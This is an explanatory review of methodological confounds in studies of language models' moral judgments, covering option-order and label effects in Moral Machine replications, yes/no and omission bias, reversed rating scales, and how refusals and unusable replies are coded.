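| Status | High | 75.1% | 49.7% | High |
| Fitness | Fit | 74.5% | 48.9% | Fit |
| Gender | Men | 74.6% | 50.6% | Women |

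If a model always picked Case 1, its answers would thus seem to match people's on number, status and fitness and differ on the rest. If it always picked Case 2, they would seem to match on species, age and gender. The results with letters confirm this reading of the table, since a model that kept answering "(B)" showed nearly the opposite of the original preferences. In all 24,831 scenarios that set passengers against pedestrians, each group was tied to the same case number. It is less clear which group a model would save by choosing Case 1, because Oh and Demberg's count lists pedestrians under Case 1, but choosing Case 1 in their example prompt saves the passengers.

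How much damage the imbalance did depends on how strongly a model leans towards one case. If it picks Case 1 with probability $q$ regardless of content, and Case 1 saves the larger group in a share $s$ of the scenarios, then its apparent preference for larger groups is

$$\Delta P = (2s - 1)(2q - 1)$$

When the scenarios are balanced, $s$ is 0.5 and the lean doesn't affect the result. With $s$ = 0.75, a model that always picks Case 1 gets 0.5, as above. But in the original wording, Llama 2 picked Case 1 in only 53% of its valid replies, which gives 0.03. That seems too small to explain its results, because a follow-up study, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025), put the same model's preference for saving men at more than 0.1. Either its lean was concentrated in the most imbalanced scenarios, or something other than the case number also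 affected its answers. Oh and Demberg's explanation fits the results with lettered options much better than the results with the original wording.

A lean towards Case 2 may also explain the answers of PaLM 2, which they did not test. PaLM 2 favoured humans, women, less fit people, people of lower status and smaller groups, which is the combination such a lean would produce. When Takemoto asked it why it had saved the smaller group, it often replied that fewer people would die. He suggested that it might have overgeneralized from its training data. A model that had picked a case number first and then added a stock justification would give the same reply.

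One of the 2024 findings is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prefer larger groups and humans. A lean towards either case can't have produced both preferences, because it pushes them in opposite directions.

### The results on balanced scenarios

Oh and Demberg gave the corrected scenarios to eight models. OLMo-SFT, a version of the open model OLMo tuned to follow instructions, picked Case 2 in 99.04% of 50,000 trials, so most of its measured preferences fell to around zero. Larger models were less biased towards one case and kept clearer preferences, though these often differed from those in the 2024 study.

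GPT-4 still chose Case 2 in 59% of trials and Case 1 in 33%. Under the original imbalance, a bias of this size toward Case 2 would create an apparent preference of about 0.14 for saving less fit people. Ahmad and Takemoto report about 0.1 for the GPT-4 family, and Oh and Demberg found no clear preference for either fit or unfit people on the balanced scenarios. The odd preference for saving less fit people in the 2024 results may therefore have been an artifact.

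They then tested four open models on 16 forms of the question, using eight wordings, each once with case numbers and once with letters. The wordings included the two swaps described above, different separators between the instruction and the scenarios, and "better for you" instead of "better for autonomous driving". The first three rows below show how often a model would switch scenarios if it decided purely by content, by place or by name. The other rows give the measured rates with case numbers, and the last column covers all 16 forms.

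| | Switches when names are exchanged | Switches when scenarios are exchanged | Same answer in all 16 forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides by content | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Decides by place | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Decides by name | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 65.0% | 51.7% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.0% | 78.2% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.8% | 43.1% | 1.28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36.7% | 19.3% | 12.61% |

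Oh and Demberg attribute Mistral's result to a preference for one label. Their figures suggest an order effect instead, because a model that preferred one label would have switched scenarios whenever the labels were swapped, and Mistral rarely switched. Most studies can't separate the two effects. For example, when Wasson and colleagues reversed their pairs of vignettes, the scene printed first was always labelled "Situation 1", so each scene's position and label changed together.

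Oh and Demberg conclude from results like the 12.61% for Llama 3.1 70B that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas. That figure may overstate the problem, because Oh and Demberg drew answers with some randomness, at a sampling temperature of 0.6, and do not report how often a model changed its answer when it saw the identical prompt twice. Changing only the separators made Llama 3.1 70B switch in about 11% of cases, and some of those switches could be due to chance.

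The test is also hard to pass even when the moral question is trivial. In a control experiment, people died in one case and were spared in the other. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 99% of the time on average with case numbers and 94% with letters, but it was right in all 16 forms for only 64.52% of these scenarios. It did worst on the form that printed "(B)" before "(A)", scoring 79%. Oh and Demberg suspect that models rarely see this layout in training. If so, some of the switches in the dilemmas were probably labelling errors, where the model favoured one scenario but gave the label of the other.

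How often the answer changed also depended heavily on the attribute being tested. For each attribute, Oh and Demberg selected about 1,000 scenarios in which the groups differed in nothing else. They compared three answers at a time (the original, a variation with case numbers and the same variation with letters) and counted a scenario as changed unless all three agreed. Choosing at random would produce a change 75% of the time. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average was 16% for humans against pets and 22% for more lives against fewer, compared with 45% for status, 59% for age and for fitness, and 70% for gender. Mistral's answers also changed least on number and species. These are the two preferences that the imbalance could not have produced together in the GPT models.

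A 70% rate for gender is not necessarily a failure. Someone who thinks gender should not matter has no reason to choose the same side each time, and Germany's ethics code for automated driving calls for this kind of equal treatment. People's preference for saving women is only about 0.1, which corresponds to saving the woman 55% of the time. Oh and Demberg did not give the 16 forms to people, so nobody knows how many human answers would stay the same across them.

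All these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages describe older models. The 16-form test by Oh and Demberg also did not include GPT-4, the model whose answers were closest to people's in 2024. Wasson and colleagues still found order effects in newer models, GPT-5.2 and four others, but these effects may differ in size or direction from those in the older models.

### Later Moral Machine studies

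Ahmad and Takemoto published their study of 52 models a month after Oh and Demberg's paper. They generated scenarios with their "previous methodology", always used the names "Case 1" and "Case 2", and carried over the four results from 2024 unchanged. They do not describe correcting the imbalance or cite the replication, so the flaw is probably still in their data.

Larger models were closer to people. The best GPT-4 version had a distance of 0.6. Llama models with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had distances of 0.7 to 0.8, while those with one to three billion had 1.2 to 1.5. Among the open models, size and distance correlated at −0.54. Commercial models had a median distance of 0.9, the same as open models above ten billion parameters. Newer versions were not reliably closer. The distance for Llama's eight-billion-parameter model rose from 0.8 in version 3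 to 1.6 in version 3.1.

The imbalance could exaggerate the effect of size. Take the approximate human values that Ahmad and Takemoto give for the six attributes in the table of the generator's imbalance: 0.7 for number, 0.6 for species, 0.5 for age, 0.3 for status, 0.2 for fitness and 0.1 for gender. On balanced scenarios, a model that always picks the same case scores zero on each, and its distance from people on these six is

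$$\sqrt{0.7^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 1.1$$

With the original imbalance, a model that always picks the same case scores 0.5 or −0.5 on each affected preference, and its distance from people rises to about 1.7, whichever case it picks. In Oh and Demberg's tests, small models had this habit most. Two small Gemma 2 models were among the furthest from people in the study, at about 2.0. They preferred humans by 0.6 and smaller groups by 0.4, close to the 0.5 on both that a model would get by always picking Case 2. Still, the imbalance is unlikely to have created the whole trend, since without it the distance would be 1.1, which is already further from people than the large models are.

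Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to 75 model configurations and found that a tenfold increase in size reduces the distance by about 21%. He refers to the 2024 paper for his method of generating scenarios and again mentions no correction. He cites Oh and Demberg only for the possibility that other prompts would change the numbers, and expects the direction of the trend to hold. He may well be right, but running the corrected program on a few small and large models would test this. The earlier results also remain in the literature, where *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, cites both the 2024 study and the one with 52 models as evidence that models often align with human moral standards.

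A fixed option order is difficult to correct for afterwards. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), Option A was always the larger, younger or higher-status group. To test whether this mattered, the researchers lowered every share of A answers by 5 and then by 10 percentage points and recalculated their rank correlations across countries. The overall correlation was 0.086 originally, 0.087 after the 5-point reduction and 0.082 after the 10-point reduction. But subtracting the same amount from every share keeps the shares in the same order, except where several reach zero and tie, so this check could barely change a rank correlation. It also assumes that position shifts every share equally, but position has little effect when a model strongly favours one option and may decide every answer when it favours neither.

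### Reversing a rating scale

Rating scales also have an order, and their labels are usually digits. The Greatest Good Benchmark, the version of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale that Marraffini and colleagues wrote for models, addresses both by averaging answers over six instructions, some of which reverse the scale. Their evidence that the instruction affects answers to these items is thin, because it comes from GPT-3.5's replies to a single statement. They repeated it ten times per instruction at temperature zero, where repeats are nearly identical and add little information.

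The six instructions change the direction of the words and the meaning of the digits separately. The table shows the replies of two models that ignore the statement, converted so that 7 always means strong agreement.

| Options as listed, from first to last | Always takes the first option | Always answers "7" |
|---|---|---|
| Words only, disagree to agree | 1 | – |
| Words only, agree to disagree | 7 | – |
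| 1 = strongly disagree … 7 = strongly agree | 1 | 7 |
| 7 = strongly agree … 1 = strongly disagree | 7 | 7 |
| 1 = strongly agree … 7 = strongly disagree | 7 | 1 |
| 7 = strongly disagree … 1 = strongly agree | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 4 | 4 |

Both habits cancel out, so both models average 4, the midpoint of the scale. People average 3.65 on impartial beneficence, so a model that always took the first option would come closer to them than most of the 15 models in the benchmark did. Marraffini and colleagues guard against this by checking the spread of the replies, which is very large for a model that jumps between 1 and 7. They chose a cut-off for the spread by eye and discarded 5 of their 30 averages, including both from Falcon 40B.

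On impartial beneficence, ten models scored significantly higher than people, two scored lower (Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus), and two were indistinguishable from them (GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B). On instrumental harm, where people average 3.31, nine models scored lower, one scored higher, and Mistral 7B was indistinguishable. Compared with people, the models thus usually endorsed a stronger duty of self-sacrifice and less harm to others. This profile matched none of the groups of professional philosophers, sorted by the moral theory they hold, that Marraffini's team used for comparison. A strict utilitarian would accept both kinds of statement, since only total well-being counts in that theory. Larger models endorsed impartial beneficence less strongly, which brought them closer to lay people.

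Averaging over reversed scales removes the direction of a bias but pulls every score towards the midpoint, 4. Suppose a model's considered answer to the harm statements is 2, but in 30% of its replies it takes the first option. Its average becomes 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6, and its gap from the human average shrinks from 1.3 points to 0.7. Its replies would have a standard deviation of about 1.9. The least variable result that Marraffini and colleagues discarded had 2.28, so they would probably have kept this model. GPT-4's match with people on impartial beneficence is therefore more convincing than Llama 3 70B's. GPT-4 averaged 3.64 with a standard deviation of 0.96, which leaves little room for replies that flip with the scale. Llama 3 70B averaged 4.01, almost exactly the midpoint, with a standard deviation of 1.75. Its answers may reflect a moderate view, or they may partly have followed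 the order of the options.

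## Why do models answer yes/no moral questions inconsistently?

A model's preference for "yes" or "no" is harder to explain than a preference for a label such as "Case 1" or "(B)", because "yes" and "no" already have meanings, while the labels get theirs from the prompt. Suppose a model answers "no" when asked whether it approves of an act, and "no" again when asked in a new conversation whether it opposes the act. It may prefer the word "no", prefer the position where "no" appears in the prompt, or tend to reject whatever a question proposes. It may also have no opinion about the act.

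Yes–no bias is a tendency to answer two questions with the same word, "yes" or "no", when consistency requires opposite answers. Omission bias is a preference for inaction over action when the outcomes are comparable. The two are easy to confuse because answering "no" to "Would you report your colleague?" also means choosing to do nothing.

### Separating "no" from doing nothing

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* describes a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. According to the article, a language model would answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call to help and when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help. The first answer means staying on the call and the second means leaving it, so neither concern for the roommate nor a preference for inaction explains both. In a variant, the call hasn't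 started and the person is already sitting with the roommate, so helping only requires staying there. Asking both questions in both situations separates four kinds of respondent.

| | On the call: leave? | On the call: stay? | With the roommate: leave? | With the roommate: stay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to help | yes | no | no | yes |
| Wants to be on the call | no | yes | yes | no |
| Prefers inaction | no | yes | no | yes |
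| Prefers the word "no" | no | no | no | no |

A researcher can't identify the reason for an answer from one question, and can identify only some of the reasons from two. If the researcher asks both questions about the person on the call, only the last respondent gives the same word twice. If the researcher asks "leave?" in both situations, the researcher can't tell the last two respondents apart.

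### The comparison with people

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared both biases in models and people. The researchers asked models either to advise someone who faced a dilemma or to answer as a person would. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the four studies. The first compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1 with a representative US sample of 285 people. It used 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the good of a group (collective action problems), such as whether to save water in a drought.

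In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not the action broke a moral rule. In the collective action problems, they seemed more altruistic than people. 404 Media reports figures that connect this apparent altruism to omission bias. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required none.

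If the two kinds of problem are equally common, the models' average is about 75%, which is 25 percentage points more altruistic than people overall. Omission bias lowers that average by 25 points when altruism requires action and raises it by 25 points when altruism requires doing nothing. A researcher who used only the first kind of problem would have concluded that models are exactly as altruistic as people. The same models would have seemed almost perfectly altruistic if the researcher had used only the second kind.

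For the second study, Cheung and colleagues recruited 474 new participants and rewrote the dilemmas in logically equivalent versions. The models again showed omission bias and also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. People's answers stayed fairly stable. The third study, with 491 people, used everyday conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where users ask whether they were in the wrong. The questions asked both about doing something and about not doing it. The gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 in the four models.

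In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The base version was trained only to predict text. The chat version was trained further to be a helpful assistant, and a third version, Centaur, was trained further on about ten million answers that people gave in psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chat version showed both biases strongly and the other two did not. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from chatbot training. One plausible reason is that the people who rate replies for this training may see each reply by itself, so they can't notice when rewording the question would reverse the advice.

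The base version's results are harder to interpret than Centaur's. A model that answered at random would show neither bias, because it would say "yes" and "no" equally often under every wording. A base model's lack of bias is therefore informative only if its answers depend on the content of the dilemmas. All three versions also belong to one model family, and other companies train their chatbots differently.

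### Mirror framing

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested omission bias on a much larger set of scenarios, 680 ambiguous ones from the collection by Scherrer and colleagues. A language model rewrote each scenario in two frames that swap the outcomes of acting and not acting. In one scenario, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the action frame, the friend waits for instructions, and the question is whether to have the friend do it. In the omission frame, the friend will kill the deer unless someone intervenes, and the question is whether to stop the friend.

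A respondent who wants the deer's suffering to end answers "yes" to having it killed in the first frame and "no" in the second, where "no" lets it die. One who objects to killing it answers "no" and then "yes". Each prefers the same outcome in both frames. A respondent who answers "no" twice lets the deer suffer in one frame and die in the other, which Lee and colleagues count as omission bias. They count two "yes" answers as action bias. A single frame could not distinguish an objection to killing the deer from a reluctance to intervene, because either could lead a respondent to refuse to have it killed.

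To find difficult scenarios, they had a language model answer each pair as five kinds of moral philosopher, such as a utilitarian and a Kantian. They kept the 218 scenarios in which at least two philosophers consistently preferred opposite outcomes. Eight models then answered these scenarios without an assigned role. The last column below is calculated from the others.

| Model | "No" in both frames (omission bias) | "Yes" in both frames (action bias) | Same outcome in both frames | "No" as a share of all answers |
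|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% | 58% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% | 42% |

In each of the three open families, the larger model had less omission bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash was instead biased towards action. The first two columns have to be compared with each other, because a model that answered at random with equal odds would answer "no" twice in 25% of scenarios and "yes" twice in another 25%. Qwen3.5 9B answered "no" twice in 27.4% of scenarios, which is evidence of a bias towards "no" only because it answered "yes" twice much less often.

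The choice of scenarios also raised the rates. The models averaged about 30% omission bias on the selected scenarios but 17% on a random sample from all 657 usable ones. Comparing the 30% with a human rate from other dilemmas therefore wouldn't show that models are more passive than people.

Mirror framing can separate a preference for inaction from a preference for an outcome, but not from a preference for the word "no", because "no" is the inactive answer in both frames. The two "leave?" questions in the roommate table have this problem. Gemma 3 12B may be reluctant to intervene, or it may say "no" to most questions that come with a difficult story. A third question in the omission frame, "Will you let your friend go ahead?", would help, because a respondent who prefers inaction would answer "yes".

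### Three possible causes of one answer

Huang argues that the usual test for yes–no bias can't identify what makes a model's answers inconsistent. When a model answers "no", it rejects the proposition, writes a particular word, and picks the option printed in a particular place. The test changes "approve" to "oppose", which reverses the answer a consistent model should give, but these three things still change together. An inconsistent pair of answers therefore shows only that something besides the model's opinion had an effect. Oh and Demberg faced a similar problem with the Moral Machine, so they swapped the case names and the scenarios separately. Huang does the equivalent for "yes" and "no".

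Nearly all of the study's 20 dilemmas come word for word from the materials of Cheung and colleagues. The 23 configurations are ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models at different reasoning settings, and they also supplied the ratings discussed earlier. The study ran 1.35 million trials in total. The main results use 18 dilemmas because some models refused to answer the other two. The study is a preprint by a single author and has no new human data. Models may also have seen these familiar dilemmas in training, although this matters less when comparing two wordings of the same dilemma.

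The questions differ in a single word: "Do you APPROVE" or "Do you OPPOSE" a course of action. The flip contrast measures how far the answers to the two are from being opposite:

$$d = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{approve}) - P(\text{no} \mid \text{oppose})$$

A consistent model has a contrast of 0. One that always says "no" has a contrast of −1, and one that always says "yes" has +1. Huang measures the contrast once with "yes" printed before "no" in the instruction ($d_{yf}$) and once with "no" printed first ($d_{nf}$), and then calculates

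$$\text{position} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{yf} - d_{nf}), \qquad \text{word} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{yf} + d_{nf})$$

The position term is positive if the model tends to choose whichever option comes first, and the word term is positive if it tends to choose "yes" in either position. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 7% of the "approve" questions and 3% of the "oppose" questions when "yes" is printed first. It then answers "no" to 97% of the "oppose" questions, so $d_{yf}$ is 0.07 − 0.97 = −0.9. When "no" is printed first, it answers "yes" to 35% of the "approve" questions and 15% of the "oppose" questions, so $d_{nf}$ is 0.35 − 0.85 = −0.5. The position term is ½(−0.9 + 0.5) = −0.2, and the word term is ½(−0.9 − 0.5) = −0.7. This model has a strong bias towards "no" and a slight bias towards whichever option is printed last. The two biases add up to 0.9 when "no" is last and partly cancel to leave 0.5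 when "no" is first.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning comes very close to this example. Its contrast with "yes" first is −0.91; position accounts for −0.21 and the word for −0.70. Averaged over the two questions, it answered "yes" less than 5% of the time when "yes" came first and about 26% of the time when "no" came first. These figures need some caution because only 43% of the planned sets of replies were complete and readable. The table shows rounded figures for nine of the 23 configurations, and its last column comes from a separate test with neutral labels.

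| Model and reasoning setting | Flip contrast, "yes" first | Position | Word | Verdict attachment, letters A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | −0.91 | −0.21 | −0.70 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, fixed budget | −0.22 | −0.07 | −0.15 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 5, none | −0.32 | −0.09 | −0.23 | +0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum | −0.04 | +0.02 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, none | +0.07 | −0.04 | +0.11 | +0.26 |
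| GPT-5.6 Luna, none | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | −0.09 | −0.07 | −0.02 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.5, high | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high | −0.03 | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.02 |

In all 23 configurations, at least one component was distinguishable from zero. Twenty still had such a component after correcting for the number of tests and excluding very small effects. The direction now varies. Most of the models that Cheung and colleagues tested leaned towards "no", but Claude Sonnet 5 leans slightly towards "yes", as does GPT-5.4 mini with a low reasoning setting (+0.19).

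A neutral respondent could honestly answer "no" to both questions, since someone who doesn't approve of an act need not oppose it, and Huang acknowledges that yes/no answers can't fully exclude this explanation. The best evidence against it comes from a second version of the test, run on three of the models, which replaces the whole question instead of one word. It asks about one course of action and then about the alternative, much as Cheung and colleagues did, so a respondent who rejects both has no course left. If neutrality caused the double "no", this version should have reduced it. Instead, the contrast grew from −0.74 to −0.94 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from −0.91 to −0.96 for Sonnet 4.5. Models were also rarely neutral when they could write freely, with 97.5% of their written answers committing to one course.

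Because these contrasts grow, two studies of the same model may also report different amounts of yes–no bias if they reword the question differently.

### Affirming both a question and its opposite

The word term still doesn't separate a preference for the word "yes" from a tendency to affirm what is asked, because "yes" is always the affirmative verdict in a yes/no question. To separate them, Huang had models answer with a letter. Half the prompts defined A as yes and B as no, and the other half reversed the definitions. The prompts also varied the order of the options and used both "approve" and "oppose", which gave eight versions. A preference for the letter A or for the first option therefore favours each verdict equally often and cancels out. If a model still chooses the affirmative letter more often than the negative one, Huang calls the difference verdict attachment.

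GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had the largest lean towards the affirmative answer, +0.42. It chose the affirmative letter about 71% of the time, whereas a model with consistent opinions would choose it 50% of the time, because each "yes" to approving a course of action would be matched by a "no" to opposing it. The lean was similar with digits (+0.38), plus and minus signs (+0.39) and the Chinese words for yes and no (+0.36). Sonnet 4.5 instead leaned strongly towards the word "no". Replacing the words with letters removed its lean towards the negative answer but introduced a preference for the letter B (−0.40).

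Huang concludes that an ordinary balanced test rates Sonnet 4.5 as the worst configuration and Luna as one of the best, while missing Luna's main bias, a strong affirmative lean. This conclusion may rely too heavily on the questions that used letters as labels. Luna answered "yes" and "no" about equally often in the yes/no questions. If it had the same lean there, something must have cancelled it, and the obvious candidate is a pull towards the word "no". But when the Chinese words for yes and no served as labels, Luna showed almost no pull towards either word (+0.02). The affirmative lean may arise only when the prompt first defines what each label means, in which case the plain yes/no questions measure Luna's opinions better than the lettered ones do. Sonnet 5's results also cast doubt on the conclusion, because its verdict attachment was +0.26 with letters but −0.10 with plus and minus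 signs.

The size of the effect also depends on how the question is reversed. When Huang replaced the whole question instead of one word, Luna's verdict attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, no longer distinguishable from zero. Its yes/no answers also began to lean towards "no", with the word term growing in size from −0.03 to −0.29. Huang therefore claims the +0.42 only for the version that swaps "approve" and "oppose". Luna's answers are inconsistent in both versions, but these results don't justify calling that inconsistency an attachment to affirming things.

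### Why undecided models are most affected

Huang compared the yes/no answers with each model's stance, the score from −1 to 1 based on its ratings of the two courses of action. The rating question had 24 versions, which differed in scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100), scale direction, moral wording, and which course they named. Across equivalent versions, the stance typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration. The moral wording, such as "acceptable" or "right", affected the stance far more than the number of points on the scale did.

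Ratings can also reveal a real difference between models. On one sacrificial dilemma, named after Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash had a stance of +0.99, close to full support for the sacrifice, while most other models were clearly against it. Gemini 3 Flash rated the sacrifice acceptable whether high or low numbers meant "acceptable", and it also chose the sacrifice when answering in its own words, so its stance is unlikely to be an artifact of the format.

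Huang contrasts the spread of 0.10 to 0.21 with yes/no effects of up to 0.9. The comparison makes ratings look better than they are, because a yes/no format can turn a small shift in stance into a large shift in choices. Adding a shift $m$ for the wording to the earlier curve for stance $\theta$ and forced choices shows how:

$$p_{\pm} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

where $p_+$ is the probability of endorsing the course when that takes a "yes", $p_-$ is the probability when it takes a "no", and a small $s$ again means an abrupt switch between the choices. The table uses invented values, with a lean towards "no" of $m$ = −0.2 and $s$ = 0.2.

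| Stance towards the course | "Yes" to approving it | "Yes" to opposing it | Flip contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (undecided) | 27% | 27% | −0.46 |
| 0.4 | 73% | 5% | −0.22 |
| 0.8 (strongly in favour) | 95% | 1% | −0.04 |

The model has the same lean in every row, a shift of 0.2, which determines many of its answers when it is undecided but changes almost none when it strongly favours the course of action. The actual answers follow this pattern, with the widest gaps between "approve" and "oppose" near a stance of zero. Measured in units of stance, the effect of the wording reached about 0.4, which is still larger than the spread of the ratings, but by much less than the raw contrasts suggest.

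A near-zero contrast can therefore mean that a model has little bias, or that too few dilemmas were close enough to reveal one. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still had a contrast of about zero, which is fairly good evidence that neither the word nor its place affects it much. Gemini 3 Flash also had a contrast near zero, but only three dilemmas were close enough to reveal a bias. The selection effect in the deer study fits this account. Omission bias was much more common on scenarios that divide imaginary philosophers, and models are probably less decided on those scenarios. Dilemmas that divide people need not have the same effect, because a sample can split evenly even if every person in it is certain.

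Huang tested the account by using Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings and the earlier fit to predict its answers to ten new dilemmas. The predicted word term was −0.44 and the observed one was −0.49. For the position term, the values were −0.37 and −0.32. Predictions for single dilemmas were weak, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. For position, the old average would have been a better predictor than the model of stance and shift. The curve therefore describes where the bias appears more reliably than it predicts individual answers.

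### What reasoning changes

Models that reason before they answer are usually more consistent, but reasoning reduces some biases more than others. With reasoning, the flip contrast shrank from −0.91 to −0.22 in Sonnet 4.5 and from −0.32 to −0.04 in Opus 5. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the position effect (from −0.13 to −0.02) but did not change the bias towards "no". GPT-5.4 mini got worse and then partly recovered, going from +0.01 to +0.19 and then +0.11 as the reasoning setting rose. Luna's contrast hardly changed, while its verdict attachment with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.22.

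A model asked to reason may not do so. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning in 96.5% of calls, and Sonnet 5 in 99.1%. When Huang allowed Sonnet 4.6 up to 8,000 tokens, it typically used seven. At the maximum setting, it used about 656. A study that reports only the setting could therefore conclude that reasoning has no effect, even though the model didn't reason.

Prompts can encourage a similar kind of deliberation. Lee and colleagues found that instructions to consider moral principles before answering "yes" or "no" reduced omission bias and made models choose the same outcome across frames more often. But lower omission bias sometimes came with more "yes" answers in both frames, which replaces a preference for inaction with a preference for action. Readers can see this shift by using all three of the rates that Lee and colleagues report, but it would look like an improvement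 if they used only the omission rate.

The effects can also change when the settings and prompts stay the same. Huang compared Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026, with reasoning off and the model's name unchanged. One measure of the order effect shrank by about half, from −0.18 to −0.09, although this measure is based on few comparisons. The yes–no contrast was −0.273 both times.

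## What happens when a model refuses or gives an unusable answer?

Some replies to yes–no questions contain neither a "yes" nor a "no", and the researcher must decide how to record them. Refusal coding is the rule for recording outputs in which the model declines to answer. The valid-response rate is the share of outputs that the researcher can assign to one of the survey's options. When that rate is low, the choice of coding rule alone can determine whether a model looks more or less willing than people to sacrifice one person for several.

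### Kinds of non-answer

A model asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley, can fail to answer in several ways, each with a rough counterpart in human surveys.

| Kind of reply | Invented example | Closest human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Policy refusal | "I can't help with that." | Skipping the item |
| Reasoned "neither" | An argument that nobody may trade lives, so neither choice is acceptable | A protest answer, which rejects the terms of the question |
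| Hedging | Points for and against, with no decision | "Don't know" |
| Unreadable output | "I'd pull the lever", when the program searches for "yes" or "no" | A mark between two boxes |

Invalid replies often combine a disclaimer with an argument. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave ten models a political questionnaire with 62 statements, four possible answers and no neutral option, and read 100 of the invalid replies. Of these, 95 emphasized that the model could not express an opinion, typically because it was an AI, a reason with no real counterpart in human surveys. Yet 63 argued both sides and 22 argued for one side. Only 6 were refusals to provide an answer. Counting all 100 as refusals would overstate the number of refusals and discard the 22 replies that argued for one side. Even careful readers can disagree about how to classify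 a reply, and the two annotators gave different labels to 18 of the 100. In 10 of those, only one annotator saw a refusal.

Models also decline in different styles, so a program that searches for stock phrases could easily catch direct refusals but miss those that come as explanations. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 refused sensitive requests directly more often than other models, while Claude models tended to give explanations.

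In Huang's study of yes–no bias, the program flagged 121 of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's replies as refusals, but 118 of them were protest answers, in which the model discussed the dilemma and declined only to put a moral question on a numeric scale. Of these, 81 were about assisted suicide. Huang left both protest answers and true refusals out of the scores, so the distinction didn't affect the results, but it would have mattered if the study had counted refusals as moral rejection.

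### One set of replies, several results

A hypothetical model answers a sacrificial dilemma 100 times. It endorses the sacrifice in 42 runs, rejects it in 28 and refuses to answer in 30. In the human reference sample, 50% endorse the sacrifice.

| Rule for the 30 refusals | Model's endorsement | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 60% (42 of 70) | The refusing runs would have split like the others |
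| Count them as rejection or inaction | 42% | Declining to answer means declining to act |
| Score each as one half | 57% | A refusal is a perfect tie between the options |
| Ask again, or instruct the model to choose | 42% to 72% | The answer given under pressure is the one the model was withholding |
| Read first-token probabilities | Unknown | The probabilities of the answer symbols express a judgment even when the model would write something else |

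The model looks more utilitarian than people if the researcher drops the refusals and less utilitarian if the researcher counts them as rejection. Nothing about the model has changed. Without any assumption about the refusals, the data support only a range. With $E$ endorsements and $R$ refusals in $N$ runs, the endorsement rate $p$ that the model would have had if it had always answered satisfies

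$$\frac{E}{N} \le p \le \frac{E+R}{N}$$

Here the range is 42% to 72%, and its width equals the refusal rate. More runs would reduce the random error but would not narrow this range. First-token probabilities can give a result outside the range because they replace the written answers in all 100 runs, not just the refusals.

The range also shows how many refusals there can be before a conclusion depends on how they are coded. If 60% of the valid answers endorse the sacrifice, the lower end of the range is 0.6 times the valid-response rate, which is above the human rate of 50% only if more than 83% of responses are valid. With 57 endorsements, 38 rejections and 5 refusals, 60% of valid answers still endorse the sacrifice, but the range is 57% to 62%, so the model is above the human rate however the refusals are coded. The human rate also has a range when people skip the item. If 4% skipped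 it and half of the rest endorsed the sacrifice, the human rate is between 48% and 52%.

### Dropping the refusals

Researchers usually drop refusals and unusable answers, which distorts the results least when non-answers have little to do with what the model would have chosen. *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, a study of social bias, offers some support for this approach, since giving models the option to skip a question barely changed their remaining answers. How often a model abstained was also a poor guide to how biased its other answers were, so a high refusal rate should not count as evidence of neutrality.

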